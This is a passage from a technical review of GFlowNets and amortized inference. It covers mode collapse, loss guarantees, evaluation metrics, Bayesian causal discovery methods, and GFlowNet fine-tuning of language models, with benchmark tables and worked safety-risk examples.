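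*Loss-Guided Auxiliary Agents for Overcoming Mode Collapse in GFlowNets* (2025) uses a chain of 100 states, with a reward of 101 at each end and 1 everywhere between. The policy starts at one end and at each state either exits or moves on. If an untrained policy exits half the time, it reaches the far end about once in 6 × 10^29 tries. Training can gradually extend its reach, but the rewards along the way give no sign of the large one at the end. By comparison, an MCMC sampler using a Metropolis–Hastings walk that proposes a step left or right with equal probability would get there in about 30,000 steps on average. The policy's chance of reaching the far end depends heavily on how often it exits before training, though. If it exits 1 per cent of the time, it gets there in 37 per cent of its tries.

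Several recent methods direct the training paths toward neglected regions. The *Loss-Guided* paper trains a second GFlowNet to visit regions where the main one has a high loss. *Avoid What You Know* (2026) also trains a second policy, which favours valuable regions that training has seldom visited. *Boosted GFlowNets* trains several networks in sequence, each concentrating on regions that the earlier ones covered too little.

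Dall'Antonia, Csillag and Mesquita (2026), in *Rethinking GFlowNet Training*, found that training also depends on how the gradient is computed. The usual update treats the distribution of training paths as fixed. A full gradient would also lower the measured loss by steering the sampler away from regions with large errors, although exploration requires visiting those regions. Their method counters this with an adversarial game that does not need a second policy.

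In *Controlling Exploration-Exploitation in GFlowNets via Markov Chain Perspectives*, Chen, Drapeau and colleagues (2026) made the mix of forward and backward policies in the loss adjustable and found up to ten times as many modes on their benchmarks. This suggests that standard training misses many modes. But if the score has no known structure, no exploration rule can guarantee that all modes have been found, because an unevaluated object could have any reward.

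### What a small loss guarantees

Real training never reaches zero loss on every path. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets*, worked out how much a small loss guarantees. For trajectory balance, their bound is

KL(p ‖ q) + KL(q ‖ p) ≤ c × √(K × average loss)

where p is the target distribution and q is the GFlowNet's. The number c measures how far the forward and backward path distributions differ and is at most 2. The coverage factor K is large when training rarely samples the paths on which they differ.

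In the valve example, the true value of the left side is 0.54. With the network's own samples, K is about 500,000 and the average loss is 0.0001. With uniform samples, K is 1.5 and the average loss is 39. The bound is about 0.77 either way. A developer who looks only at the loss would think the same network was nearly perfect in the first case and terrible in the second. She can't compute K in practice, because it depends on the target distribution.

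Hu and colleagues also prove that, under suitable conditions, the average loss after T training updates falls in proportion to 1/T until it reaches a floor set by what the network can't represent. The conditions include good coverage and a training distribution that doesn't shift too fast. Replay and tempering can help meet these conditions. They acknowledge that the conditions need checking for real neural networks.

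Some networks can't represent the right policy. *When Do GFlowNets Learn the Right Distribution?* (da Silva, Alves and colleagues, 2025) studies graph neural networks, a common choice when the objects are graphs. A standard graph neural network can't distinguish certain pairs of actions, even when they lead to different graphs, so it must give them equal probability. In four test cases with eight-node graphs, two such actions led to rewards of 0.1 and 0.9, but the network stayed at 50/50 throughout training. It learned the right probabilities when it was given a representation of the graph each action would produce.

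The harm from an imbalance also depends on where it occurs. In the two-node example, one extra unit of flow through A→B changes the three probabilities from 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2 to 1/7, 3/7 and 3/7. The total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences, is 0.095. In a large tree, an error near the start can do more harm because the extra flow can spread over many objects or all end up at one.

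### Measuring the error

Researchers often judge GFlowNets by the number of modes they find or by the rewards of their best samples. In a typical experiment, Whitammer and colleagues generated 2,048 peptide sequences with each method and compared the best 100, using a classifier's estimate of antimicrobial activity as the reward.

| Training method | Mean reward of the best 100 | Average edit distance between them |
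|---|---|---|
| GFlowNet, trajectory balance | 0.85 | 18.35 |
| GFlowNet, detailed balance | 0.78 | 12.61 |
| MCMC | 0.75 | 12.56 |

This is useful evidence for someone looking for new antibiotics, but it doesn't show that any of the methods samples peptides in the right proportions.

da Silva and colleagues show how badly such measures can mislead. One popular "accuracy" score divides the average reward of the samples by the average reward under the target and caps the result at 100 per cent. In the two-node example, a policy that always adds B→A has an average reward of 3, while the correct policy has 2.33. It gets a perfect score even though it never produces the other two graphs. In their experiments, two GFlowNet variants that provably sample from the wrong distribution scored 100 per cent, while a correctly designed one scored 93.7 per cent on sets and 81.4 per cent on bags, which are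 sets with repeats. The faulty variants also found more high-reward objects. This is a reason to be careful with Chen and colleagues' tenfold increase in modes.

Their alternative, flow consistency in subgraphs (FCS), compares probabilities within small batches of objects:

1. Draw a random batch of finished objects.
2. Estimate the probability that the GFlowNet gives to each one. If there are too many paths to add up, sample some backward from the object and average P_F(path) / P_B(path | x).
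3. Rescale these probabilities to add up to 1 within the batch, and do the same with the rewards.
4. Compute the total variation distance between the two, and average it over many batches.

Z cancels in step 3, so the measure can be computed without it. In the two-node example with the extra unit of flow, the batch of A→B and B→A has probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5. The targets are 0.4 and 0.6, so the error is 0.1. The batch of the empty graph and B→A has no error, because the mistake affects both equally. The average error over all three pairs is 0.061.

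If every possible batch has a positive probability, FCS is zero only when the distribution is exactly right. Its rank correlation with the true total variation distance was 0.99 on sets and 0.90 on sequences, and FCS was up to a thousand times faster to compute than that distance. But the batches come from a sampling policy, so a mode that this policy never reaches can't affect FCS.

### Objects that training never visited

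In most applications, training visits only a tiny part of the space, so the network has to generalise to the rest, and some evidence suggests that it can. In a problem with about 10^16 possible molecules, Whitammer and colleagues found that the log-probability of sampling a held-out molecule correlated with its log-reward, most strongly when the network was trained with trajectory balance. *Investigating Generalization Behaviours of Generative Flow Networks* (Atanackovic and Bengio, 2024) reports that the functions a GFlowNet has to learn contain structure that helps it generalise, but that GFlowNets are sensitive to off-policy training.

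A sampler can visit most of the space during training and still learn the wrong distribution. In *Generalization and Distributed Learning of GFlowNets*, da Silva, Souza and colleagues (2025) trained a GFlowNet to build sets of a fixed size from numbered items, each of which contributes to the reward. The training paths never included item 1. With sets of three drawn from 32 items, for example, 90.6 per cent of all sets don't contain item 1, so training can cover all of those and give no information about it. The network failed to learn the right distribution even after covering over 90 per cent of the space, whereas one that took some random actions succeeded. A posterior over theories could go wrong in the same way if training missed all the theories with one particular mechanism.

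da Silva and colleagues also derived the first useful statistical guarantees for GFlowNets on unseen paths. From 30,000 training paths, they obtained upper bounds on the FCS error that were below 1, its largest possible value, on four benchmark tasks. The proof assumes that the paths are independent draws from a fixed distribution, while most GFlowNets choose their training paths with a policy that keeps changing. A further analysis in the paper gives weaker guarantees when paths are longer or when the target distribution is concentrated on a few objects. Both are likely in a posterior over detailed theories, which take many steps to build and can differ enormously in how well they fit the data.

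## How well does amortized inference recover causal structures?

Causal graphs are among the simplest theories that predict the effects of an action. They're also convenient for testing inference methods, because researchers can simulate data from a known graph and check what a method recovers.

### Why one graph is not enough

Suppose pump speed and pressure at the water plant both follow bell curves with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, have a correlation of 0.8, and share no hidden common cause. Speed may drive pressure, or pressure may drive speed through a controller. Passive data can't distinguish these two causal graphs, but they imply different results if an operator sets the speed to 2. If speed drives pressure, the pressure will average 1.6 and exceed a safety limit of 2 about 25 per cent of the time. If pressure drives speed, the operator's action doesn't affect the pressure, which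 will exceed the limit about 2 per cent of the time. With equal weights on the two graphs, the risk of exceeding the limit is about 14 per cent.

Graphs that imply the same conditional independences form a Markov equivalence class. The 25 graphs on three nodes fall into 11 such classes. Without further assumptions, even unlimited observational data can identify only the class, and a small data set often leaves several classes plausible. *Generative Flow Networks* warns that choosing one of the equivalent models arbitrarily could lead to unsafe decisions. A posterior over graphs instead assigns a probability to each of them.

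### DAG-GFlowNet

DAG-GFlowNet (2022) was the first GFlowNet for this problem. It adds one arrow at a time, using a mask to rule out arrows that would close a loop. An arrow from i to j closes a loop if a path already leads from j to i, so the sampler keeps a table of which nodes can reach which. When it adds an arrow from i to j, every node that can reach i can also reach everything j can reach. Updating the table takes on the order of d² operations for d nodes, much less than searching the graph for loops at every step.

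Scoring also takes little computation. The log of prior times likelihood is a sum with one term per variable, and each term depends only on that variable and its parents. Adding an arrow into variable j therefore changes only j's term, and the detailed balance loss uses only this change in the score. The terms have closed formulas for discrete variables and for linear relationships with Gaussian noise, but not for most other relationships.

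The policy is a transformer that takes all d² possible arrows as input and outputs a probability of stopping and a probability for each arrow it could add. With 50 nodes there are 2,500 inputs, so ordinary attention would compare 6.25 million pairs. DAG-GFlowNet instead uses linear attention, whose computation grows in proportion to the number of inputs.

*Bayesian Structure Learning with Generative Flow Networks* compares a GFlowNet's approximate posterior with the exact one, using 100 observations simulated from each of 20 random five-node graphs and scoring all 29,281 possible graphs. The GFlowNet's probabilities for individual arrows and longer directed paths correlated strongly with the exact ones. With 20 nodes, where enumeration is impossible, it was competitive with MCMC and variational methods at recovering the true graph. With 50 nodes, its results varied more, and the paper suggests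 that the network may have been underfitting.

They also used real measurements of 11 proteins in human immune cells, from a 2005 data set that most papers in this field use. Biologists have a consensus graph for these proteins with 17 arrows, though it may be incomplete. The expected structural Hamming distance (SHD) is the average number of arrows that must be added, removed or reversed to turn a sampled graph into the reference graph. The AUROC is the probability that a random true arrow gets a higher score than a random absent one, so 0.5 is chance level. The last row of the table was calculated for this report as a comparison.

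| Method | Average number of arrows | Expected SHD (lower is better) | AUROC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAG-GFlowNet | 11.25 | 22.88 | 0.541 |
| Gadget (MCMC) | 10.59 | 21.77 | 0.479 |
| DiBS (variational) | 12.62 | 23.32 | 0.518 |
| BCD Nets (variational) | 4.14 | 18.14 | 0.510 |
| Bootstrap GES (repeated classical search) | 11.11 | 23.07 | 0.548 |
| Graph with no arrows | 0 | 17 | 0.5 |

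No method did much better than chance, and a graph with no arrows has a lower SHD than any of them. BCD Nets came closest to that SHD by proposing few arrows, and its 1,000 samples contained only two different graphs. Either the methods approximate the posterior badly, or these 853 passive observations contain little information about the consensus graph under a linear model.

A second test added data from interventions on the cells. It can separate these explanations because dynamic programming gives the exact probability of each arrow. The exact posterior had an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.700 for DAG-GFlowNet and 0.665 for MCMC. So the data contained useful information, and both approximations lost a good part of it.

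More data can make training harder. If one arrow improves the fit by 0.05 log units per observation, 100 observations favor the graph with the arrow by a factor of about 150, and 5,000 observations favor it by a factor of about 10^108. The network has to match these jumps between neighboring graphs. Rescaling the scores would shrink the jumps, but the sampler would then learn a flatter distribution than the posterior.

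### Adding the strengths of the arrows

Predicting how far pressure will rise requires both a graph and its mechanisms, which describe how each variable depends on its parents. *Bayesian learning of Causal Structure and Mechanisms with GFlowNets and Variational Bayes* (Nishikawa-Toomey, Deleu and colleagues, 2022) introduced VBG, which alternates between training a GFlowNet over graphs, with the distribution of arrow strengths held fixed, and updating that distribution with a closed-form formula that averages over sampled graphs. This method works for linear mechanisms.

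VBG makes two approximations that matter for the posterior. It uses one shared distribution of arrow strengths for all graphs and sets the strengths of absent arrows to zero, although the right strength for one arrow can depend on which others are present. Nishikawa-Toomey and colleagues suspect that this biases the results. To stop the distribution from collapsing onto a single graph, they also multiply the log-likelihood by 0.1 when training the GFlowNet, so the evidence counts for a tenth of its real weight. Applied to the three valve theories, the same scaling would change posteriors of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 to 0.37, 0.34 and 0.29, and raise the estimated risk of harm from 0.042 to 0.18. It overstates the risk here only because the dangerous theory fits the evidence worst.

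Deleu, Nishikawa-Toomey and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Bayesian Inference of Graphical Structure and Parameters*, use a single GFlowNet, JSP-GFN, to infer both the graph and its parameters. It builds the graph one arrow at a time, then draws the parameters of every mechanism from normal distributions that depend on the finished graph. The reward for a graph and its parameters is their joint prior times their likelihood. Because this doesn't require averaging over the parameters in advance, the mechanisms can be neural networks. Training can also use small batches of observations to estimate the reward.

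The main test again used 20 data sets of 100 observations from five-node linear models, for which the exact posterior is known.

| Method | Typical error in an arrow's probability | Correlation with exact probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| JSP-GFN | 0.018 | 0.998 |
| BCD Nets | 0.215 | 0.819 |
| VBG | 0.237 | 0.816 |
| DiBS | 0.312 | 0.737 |
| MCMC (Metropolis–Hastings) | 0.357 | 0.067 |

JSP-GFN's error of 0.018 is excellent, and small enough to be useful in a decision. The MCMC result is suspiciously bad for problems with only five nodes. The chains had probably not run long enough to converge, which makes them a weak baseline.

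It's less clear how well JSP-GFN works on larger graphs. Deleu and colleagues found that with 20 variables it predicted held-out data better than every other method on linear models and about as well as the others on nonlinear ones. Nishikawa-Toomey and colleagues, some of whom also worked on JSP-GFN, found that it did poorly with 20 and 50 variables and that VBG beat it with 20. To simulate their data, Deleu and colleagues drew arrow strengths from a bell curve around zero, while the VBG team kept every strength between 0.5 and 2 in absolute value. The stronger arrows make the measurements larger, and the VBG team suspects that this destabilised JSP-GFN's training, which would mean that a change in the scale of the data was enough to make the method fail.

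JSP-GFN also had trouble with larger data sets. If a sampler matches the posterior, its log-probability for a graph should rise by one unit for each unit of log-reward. JSP-GFN came close to this on 100 of the protein measurements but not on all 4,200. It did slightly worse than MCMC on held-out protein data but much better on a set of 61 genes.

All these results are from 2022 and 2023, and the GFlowNets need retraining for every new data set. More recent papers train one network on many simulated data sets instead.

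### Networks trained across many data sets

Amortized inference of causal structures uses the same method as neural posterior estimation, with a random graph as the unknown and a simulated table as the data. AVICI, an early system of this kind, returns a probability for every possible arrow in the graph in one pass.

However, a list of arrow probabilities contains less information than a posterior over graphs. In the pump example, the correct probability is 0.5 for each direction. If we draw the two arrows independently, we get no arrow a quarter of the time and a loop another quarter, although the posterior rules out both. An earlier paper, *A Meta-Learning Approach to Bayesian Causal Discovery* (Dhir and others), trained a network to approximate the posterior over whole graphs. *Estimating Interventional Distributions with Uncertain Causal Graphs through Meta-Learning* (Dhir, Diaconu and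 colleagues, 2025) reports that this network recovered those posteriors accurately but couldn't predict the effects of interventions.

Their own network, MACE-TNP, predicts the effects directly. For each training example, they draw a graph and mechanisms, simulate between 50 and 750 passive observations, and then fix one variable at chosen values and simulate again. The network receives the passive data and the chosen values, and learns to predict another variable. As with a prior-data fitted network, the ideal output is the posterior predictive distribution, here averaged over all graphs and mechanisms. The network outputs a mixture of bell curves, so for the pump it could give exactly the right answer, an equal mixture of a bell curve around 1.6 and a wider one around 0. But it wouldn't show which graph each curve came from.

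The most informative test used two variables and linear mechanisms, for which the exact Bayesian prediction has a formula. In one version, the noise variances were known, which makes the causal direction identifiable. In the other, the direction was not identifiable. As the number of observations grew, the network's output converged to the exact prediction in both versions. It converged to the true effect of the intervention only in the first, because no method can learn the direction in the second from passive data. Adding five observations from a real intervention brought the output closer to the truth.

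Dhir and colleagues compared MACE-TNP with five other methods on three-variable data. Some of the data came from random smooth functions known as Gaussian processes, and the rest came from random neural networks. The scores below are negative log-probabilities of the true outcomes, so lower is better.

| Method | Gaussian-process data | Neural-network data |
|---|---|---|
| MACE-TNP, trained on the same kind of data | 563.9 | 527.9 |
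| MACE-TNP, trained on both kinds | 583.9 | 531.0 |
| MACE-TNP, trained on the other kind | 678.0 | 608.3 |
| Best competing method | 628.5 | 588.0 |

MACE-TNP clearly outperforms its competitors when its training covers the test data. When its training doesn't, it performs worse than the best competitor on both kinds of data, and on Gaussian-process data it performs worse than every competitor that averages over graphs. Training on both kinds nearly removes the problem, but only because the developers knew which two kinds would appear in the test.

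MACE-TNP again had the best scores with 20, 30 and 40 variables. The same experiment gives some direct evidence for keeping a posterior over graphs. Two of the baselines model the mechanisms with Gaussian processes. At 20 variables, the one that averages over graphs scored 702, which is better than the 943 scored by the one that uses a single graph. On the protein data, with no retraining, MACE-TNP scored 999 and its strongest rival 1,001, with uncertainties of more than 100 on each, so that test doesn't show which is better.

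### Finding the cause of a fault

When a system starts to fail, many measurements become abnormal at once, and an engineer wants to know where the trouble began. *PRIM* (Lohse, Dhir et al., 2026) trains a network to find the root cause from data from normal operation, data from the faulty period, and a list of variables known to be abnormal. The network outputs a score for each variable as a possible root cause, averaged over all graphs and mechanisms.

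The root cause of a fault can be identifiable even if the causal graph isn't. Suppose two sensors upstream of a pump are correlated and nobody can tell which drives the other. If the pump breaks, its relationship to the sensors changes while their relationship to each other stays the same, so the pump is the root cause under either graph. Lohse and colleagues prove that the full distributions before and during the fault identify the root causes if there are no hidden common causes or loops, the healthy mechanisms don't change, and the effects of the fault don't cancel out.

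PRIM's training data consisted of sparse random graphs with several kinds of fault, including shifted averages, extra noise and variables stuck at one value. The strength of the faults was tuned so that a standard statistical test would detect over 90 per cent of them. Training therefore included few faults too subtle for such a test, although engineers may need the most help with those.

On simulated systems of up to 100 variables, with 100 normal and 10 faulty observations, PRIM ranked the true cause first more often than the other methods, including some that had the true graph. A pass took 7 milliseconds regardless of the number of variables. The results on realistic systems are more mixed:

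| Test | PRIM | Best other method without a known graph |
|---|---|---|
| PetShop: about 44 cloud services, 48 faults | 0.79 | 0.78 (simple correlation) |
| CausRCA: a whole factory system | 0.27 | 0.24 (TimeRank) |
| CausRCA: its separate subsystems | 0.61 | 0.75 (Baro) |

The PetShop figure is the share of faults whose true cause was among the top three candidates, and the CausRCA figures are similar scores that also increase the higher the true cause ranks. On PetShop, a simple correlation does almost exactly as well as averaging over all causal graphs. Lohse and colleagues attribute the low score on the whole factory to a mismatch between the factory and the training distribution.

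Using PRIM's scores as probabilities also requires care. When a training example has two root causes, the target is 0.5 for each, and both parts need repair. The ideal output is also 0.5 for each when there is one root cause and the data can't distinguish between two candidates, although only one part needs repair.

### Pretraining on a wider range of simulations

An obvious response to these mismatches is to train on more varied simulations. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *TabCausal* that networks trained on narrow simulators learn shortcuts, and that this largely explains why earlier pretrained networks often performed worse than classical methods. They train their network on many types of graph, mechanism and noise, with varying numbers of variables and observations, both with and without interventions. The network alternates attention across variables and across observations,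 and returns a probability for each arrow. The training does not rule out loops, so a user who needs a DAG has to remove them afterwards.

TabCausal had the best average rank on seven families of synthetic data. Li and colleagues also built a benchmark of 100 scenarios with named variables from ten domains. A language model wrote the scenarios under human rules, and a simulator generated data from each one. The F1 score combines the share of predicted causal arrows that are correct with the share of true arrows found. With passive data only, GIES, a classical greedy search, had the highest F1 at 0.698, and TabCausal came second. With interventions added, GIES rose to 0.882, but TabCausal scored higher. SEA, an older pretrained network, scored 0.471 without interventions and 0.321 with them.

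This is progress, since a pretrained network now beats strong classical methods when it has interventional data. But the benchmark uses simulated data, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that large graphs and some cases with only observational data remain difficult.

### What can a trained network identify?

Classical methods recover the right equivalence class from enough data under stated assumptions. A network that maps a table straight to a graph has no such list of assumptions, and Sypniewski, Olko and colleagues (2025), in *Amortized Causal Discovery with Prior-Fitted Networks*, call the theory of these fully amortized methods poorly understood. Their own method amortizes only the step in which a pretrained network, TabPFN, estimates how probable the held-out data are for each variable and each candidate set of parents. A graph's score is the sum of these log-probabilities minus a penalty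 per arrow, and a reinforcement learning algorithm searches for high-scoring graphs. An earlier theorem shows that the best-scoring graph belongs to the true equivalence class if the penalty is small enough. Sypniewski and colleagues say their method keeps this guarantee.

Better likelihood estimates do help. On five-node graphs with 125 observations, an average of about 3,137 wrong graphs scored higher than the right one when ordinary neural networks estimated the likelihoods. With TabPFN, the average was 0.07, and it fell to zero with 250 or more observations. The next table gives the distance from the true equivalence class in four larger tests (lower is better).

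| Data | Their method | DCDI (neural) | PC (classical) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, 10 variables | 1.44 | 17.30 | 18.40 |
| Synthetic, 30 variables | 17.52 | 38.90 | 59.80 |
| Simulated gene activity | 31.56 | 29.10 | 30.90 |
| Physical test rig, 20 variables | 44 | 49 | 38 |

The large advantage on synthetic data disappears on the other two. Sypniewski and colleagues suggest that TabPFN's training data resembled their synthetic tests. This also weakens the guarantee, because the theorem applies to the true likelihood, which the network only approximates, with an accuracy that depends on its training data. The search also has to find the best graph, and no theorem ensures that it will.

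A theoretical result supports fully amortized methods, and Dhir and colleagues cite it for theirs. As with neural posterior estimation, the ideal network returns the exact Bayesian answer under the training distribution. If the causal direction is identifiable under that distribution, the posterior concentrates on the right graph as data accumulate, provided the simulator covers the truth. If the direction is not identifiable, the posterior stays spread out. Li and colleagues similarly treat the training distribution as part of the model and do not claim that TabCausal finds a unique graph from arbitrary passive data.

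So the simulator's settings determine what a network can identify, possibly without anyone noticing. Linear models with bell-shaped noise are identifiable if every variable has the same noise variance, as Nishikawa-Toomey and colleagues note about their own simulations. Suppose a developer trains a network on such data and gives it the pump measurements, still with a correlation of 0.8. If the pressure readings have 1.67 times the standard deviation of the speed readings, the equal-variance assumption holds if speed drives pressure but not if pressure drives speed. If someone records the pressure in units 2.8 times as large, the ratio falls to 0.6 and the reverse is true. With enough data, the ideal network would be almost certain that speed drives pressure before the change of units, and that pressure drives speed after it. It would have computed the posterior correctly both times, and the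 theoretical result would still hold.

The result for fully amortized methods is therefore the more relevant one for a guardrail, but it depends heavily on the simulator. Sypniewski and colleagues rely on a guarantee about the best graph, and their search maximizes the average score. Like the policy that always adds the highest-scoring arrow, this favors putting all the probability on one graph, whereas a guardrail also needs the probabilities of the other graphs.

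### Accuracy of graphs and accuracy of probabilities

The tests vary a lot in size, and the comparisons with an exact posterior are all small.

| Method | Most variables tested | Real or realistic data | Comparison with an exact posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAG-GFlowNet | 50 | 11 proteins | Five nodes; arrow ranking only on 11 proteins |
| VBG | 50 | 11 proteins | Five nodes |
| JSP-GFN | 61 | 11 proteins, 61 genes | Five nodes |
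| MACE-TNP | 40 | 11 proteins | Two nodes |
| PRIM | 100 | Cloud services, factory | None in the main experiments |
| Prior-fitted likelihoods | 30 | Simulated genes, physical rig | None |

TabCausal's main measures, like most of the others at larger sizes, compare the output with the one true graph. A method can't score better on such measures by being uncertain when it should be. In the pump example, a sampler that draws each direction half the time has an expected SHD of 0.5. One that always draws the same direction is right half the time, so its average over many such problems is also 0.5. MACE-TNP's score is better here, because a method lowers its expected score by giving accurate probabilities. But a good score can come from sharp predictions as well as from calibrated ones, and the average is little evidence of how well a method predicts rare outcomes.

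None of the main experiments checks calibration directly, for example by testing whether arrows given a probability of 5 per cent are present 5 per cent of the time. A correct ranking does not guarantee an accurate risk estimate. If a network gave theory C a probability of 0.5 per cent instead of 5 per cent, with A and B in the right proportion, the three theories would still be in the right order, but the estimated risk of opening the valve would fall from 0.042 to 0.016.

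## How well does amortized inference work for language models?

The causal graphs in the last section have a fixed list of variables, but many theories that matter for safety, such as an explanation of why a pressure reading dropped, are easier to state in words. Language models assign probabilities to text, so they could supply a prior and a likelihood for hypotheses written in ordinary language. Inference would still require a way to sample from the posterior.

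### Why left-to-right sampling is not enough

A language model writes one token at a time, and the probability of each token depends only on the text before it. This makes it easy to continue a passage but hard to fill a gap in one. Suppose a plant log starts with X, "The pump was running normally", and ends with Y, "The pressure fell to zero". Assume that one sentence, Z, is missing between them and that there are only three candidates for it.

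| Missing sentence Z | p(Z given X) | p(Y given X and Z) | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The operator logged a reading. | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 | 0.08 |
| An alarm sounded. | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.0009 | 0.08 |
| A pipe burst. | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.0090 | 0.83 |

Bayes' rule gives the last column:

p(Z | X, Y) = p(Z | X) × p(Y | X, Z) / p(Y | X)

The numerator is easy to compute for any given Z, because it is the product of the token probabilities from one pass of the model over the whole text. The denominator is the sum of that numerator over every possible Z, and a twenty-token Z has about 10^94 possible values.

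A model that writes Z without looking ahead produces "A pipe burst" 1 per cent of the time instead of 83 per cent. Choosing even the first token of Z correctly requires the probability of Y given that token, which means summing over all the ways to finish Z. A developer could let the model write freely and keep only the drafts that continue with Y. In this example that takes about 93 drafts per success, and a real sentence Y is usually far less probable.

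Sampling at a low temperature has a similar problem. A temperature T below 1 raises each text's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results, which favours the more probable texts. Suppose a sentence starts with word A with probability 0.6 and then continues in one of ten equally likely ways, or starts with word B with probability 0.4 and continues in only one way. The B sentence is the most probable, at 0.4 against 0.06 for each A sentence. At T = 0.5, it should come up 82 per cent of the time, but the usual shortcut of applying the temperature to each token separately produces it only 31 per cent of the time.

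A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes between a question and its answer. *Amortizing Intractable Inference in Large Language Models* (Hu, Jain and colleagues, 2023) treats it as another missing passage, with the question as X, the reasoning as Z and the correct answer as Y. The posterior then gives higher probability to reasoning that is plausible given the question and likely to lead to the correct answer.

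### Fine-tuning a model to sample its own posterior

Hu and colleagues make a copy of a pretrained model and train the copy as a GFlowNet. The original model stays fixed and provides the reward:

1. Take a pair X and Y from the training data, and sample passages Z.
2. Insert each Z between X and Y. The reward R(Z) is the original model's probability for the combined text.
3. Compare the copy's probability for Z with the reward, using subtrajectory balance, and adjust the copy to reduce the mismatch.

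Generating text from left to right gives only one path to each passage, so the method needs no backward policy. The copy can stop after any token, so the loss can avoid estimating flows the way DAG-GFlowNet does. To save computation, training changes only a small set of added weights, for example 80 million for a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

The training passages come from the copy itself, a tempered version of the copy, and a replay buffer of earlier passages. In several experiments, Hu and colleagues also put good passages into the buffer before training began.

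The copy receives both X and Y when it fills a gap in a story, but only X when it reasons, because the answer to a new question is unknown. It samples several chains of reasoning, and the original model gives an answer after each one. Hu and colleagues call this Bayesian model averaging, although the chains are weighted by the copy's probabilities rather than the original model's. Suppose the original model gives 80 per cent probability to a line of reasoning that concludes "safe" 90 per cent of the time, and 20 per cent to one that concludes "safe" 10 per cent of the time. Its averaged probability of "safe" is 74 per cent. If every similar training question has the answer "safe", the ideal copy gives the first line of reasoning 97 per cent, and the average rises to 88 per cent. The training answers justify some extra confidence, but the method does not ensure that the increase is the right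 size.

### Random numbers

In the clearest test of whether the method samples from the right distribution, Hu and colleagues prompted GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, for a random integer drawn uniformly between 0 and 100. Before training with the method, the model produced some numbers far more often than others. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from its output to the uniform distribution was 3.37, about what it would be if the model picked evenly from only three or four of the numbers.

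They then tried proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that maximises the average reward. Every valid number earned the same reward, so favouring one over another did not change the average. The model learned to produce valid numbers, but their distribution stayed heavily skewed.

GFlowNet training reduced the divergence to 9.75 × 10^-5. Hu and colleagues plot 512,000 generated numbers, and random noise alone would give a perfect sampler an expected divergence of about 9.8 × 10^-5 on that many draws. If they calculated the divergence from those draws, the trained model was indistinguishable from a perfect sampler by this measure.

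However, the task has only 101 possible outputs, all with the same reward, and training can visit each many times. As Hu and colleagues point out, supervised training on random numbers would also have worked. The test shows that the objective can correct a badly skewed language model, but not that it can find rare hypotheses among 10^94 passages.

### Continuations and missing sentences

In the next experiment, Hu and colleagues trained GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, to sample likely next sentences at a low temperature T. The prompts came from web pages, and the reward was the original model's probability for the sentence, raised to the power 1/T. They drew eight sentences per prompt and recorded the highest probability and how much the sentences differed in meaning. At lower temperatures, the GFlowNet-trained model found more probable sentences than diverse beam search, the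 strongest baseline. With five times as much computation, beam search found sentences that were about as probable, but they were noticeably less varied. For example, after a prompt about making hockey popular in Houston, beam search produced "That's why I'm here" and "That's why I'm doing this."

To test how well the method fills in missing sentences, they used five-sentence stories with the fourth sentence removed. None of the pretrained models they tried gave plausible stories a high probability, so they first fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on the whole story collection. They then trained the GFlowNet on 900 stories and tested it on 100 new ones. GPT-4 rated the completed stories for coherence from 1 to 5. The GFlowNet's stories averaged 3.4, compared with 2.7 for supervised fine-tuning, 2.4 for prompting and 4.3 for the original stories. The quality of the GFlowNet's sentences varied. In one story,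 a man's beer bottle bursts in the freezer and he drinks a warm beer instead. One of the GFlowNet's suggestions for the sentence in between was "He decided to stop drinking beer," which doesn't fit the ending.

Both experiments show better text, but like the peptide experiment described earlier, neither measures whether the model samples in the right proportions.

### Classifying reviews from a few examples

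Hu and colleagues then trained GPT-J to decide whether a sentence from a movie data set is objective or subjective. The trained copy writes a reason of at most five tokens to complete "This review is ...", and the original model then gives the label. The prediction is the most common label across ten reasons. The table shows the percentage of correct labels.

| Method | 10 labels | 20 labels | 50 labels |
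|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt | 61.3 | 61.8 | 65.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 64.3 | 69.1 | 89.7 |
| GFlowNet | 71.4 | 81.1 | 87.7 |
| GFlowNet, then supervised fine-tuning | 75.2 | 78.7 | 89.9 |
| GFlowNet without reasons placed in the buffer | 64.7 | 68.7 | 77.0 |

The GFlowNet is clearly better than supervised fine-tuning with 10 or 20 labels, but slightly worse with 50. The paper's headline gain of 10.9 points with 10 labels comes from combining the two methods, while the GFlowNet alone gains 7.1 points.

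The last row shows that the GFlowNet's performance depends heavily on exploration. Before training, Hu and colleagues prompted the original model to suggest reasons for the known labels and stored these in the buffer. Without this step, the GFlowNet is no better than supervised fine-tuning when both have 10 or 20 labels, and much worse when both have 50.

The sampled reasons are often poor explanations. The most common one for subjective items was that the review is "about a movie review", which also appeared in 7 per cent of the samples for objective items. The posterior gives more probability to any phrase that makes the correct label more likely, even if the phrase doesn't explain the label. High accuracy is therefore only weak evidence that the sampled reasoning is a sensible explanation of the data.

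### Arithmetic with a calculator

The last task was to add and subtract single-digit numbers step by step. Whenever GPT-J wrote an equals sign, a calculator evaluated the two terms before it, so the model had to split longer problems into two-term steps. The training problems had three or four numbers, and some test problems had five. Hu and colleagues placed 50 worked solutions in the buffer and gave the model another 1,000 problems with answers only. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

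| Method | 3 numbers | 4 numbers | 5 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 worked examples in the prompt | 35.5 | 21.0 | 10.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 72.1 | 19.6 | 12.8 |
| PPO | 30.6 | 13.7 | 5.6 |
| GFlowNet, 50 worked solutions in the buffer | 95.2 | 75.4 | 40.7 |
| GFlowNet, none in the buffer | 22.6 | 5.8 | 3.4 |

These are large gains, especially on problems longer than any in training, but they depended on having a few worked solutions in the buffer. Without them, the GFlowNet did worse than PPO at every length.

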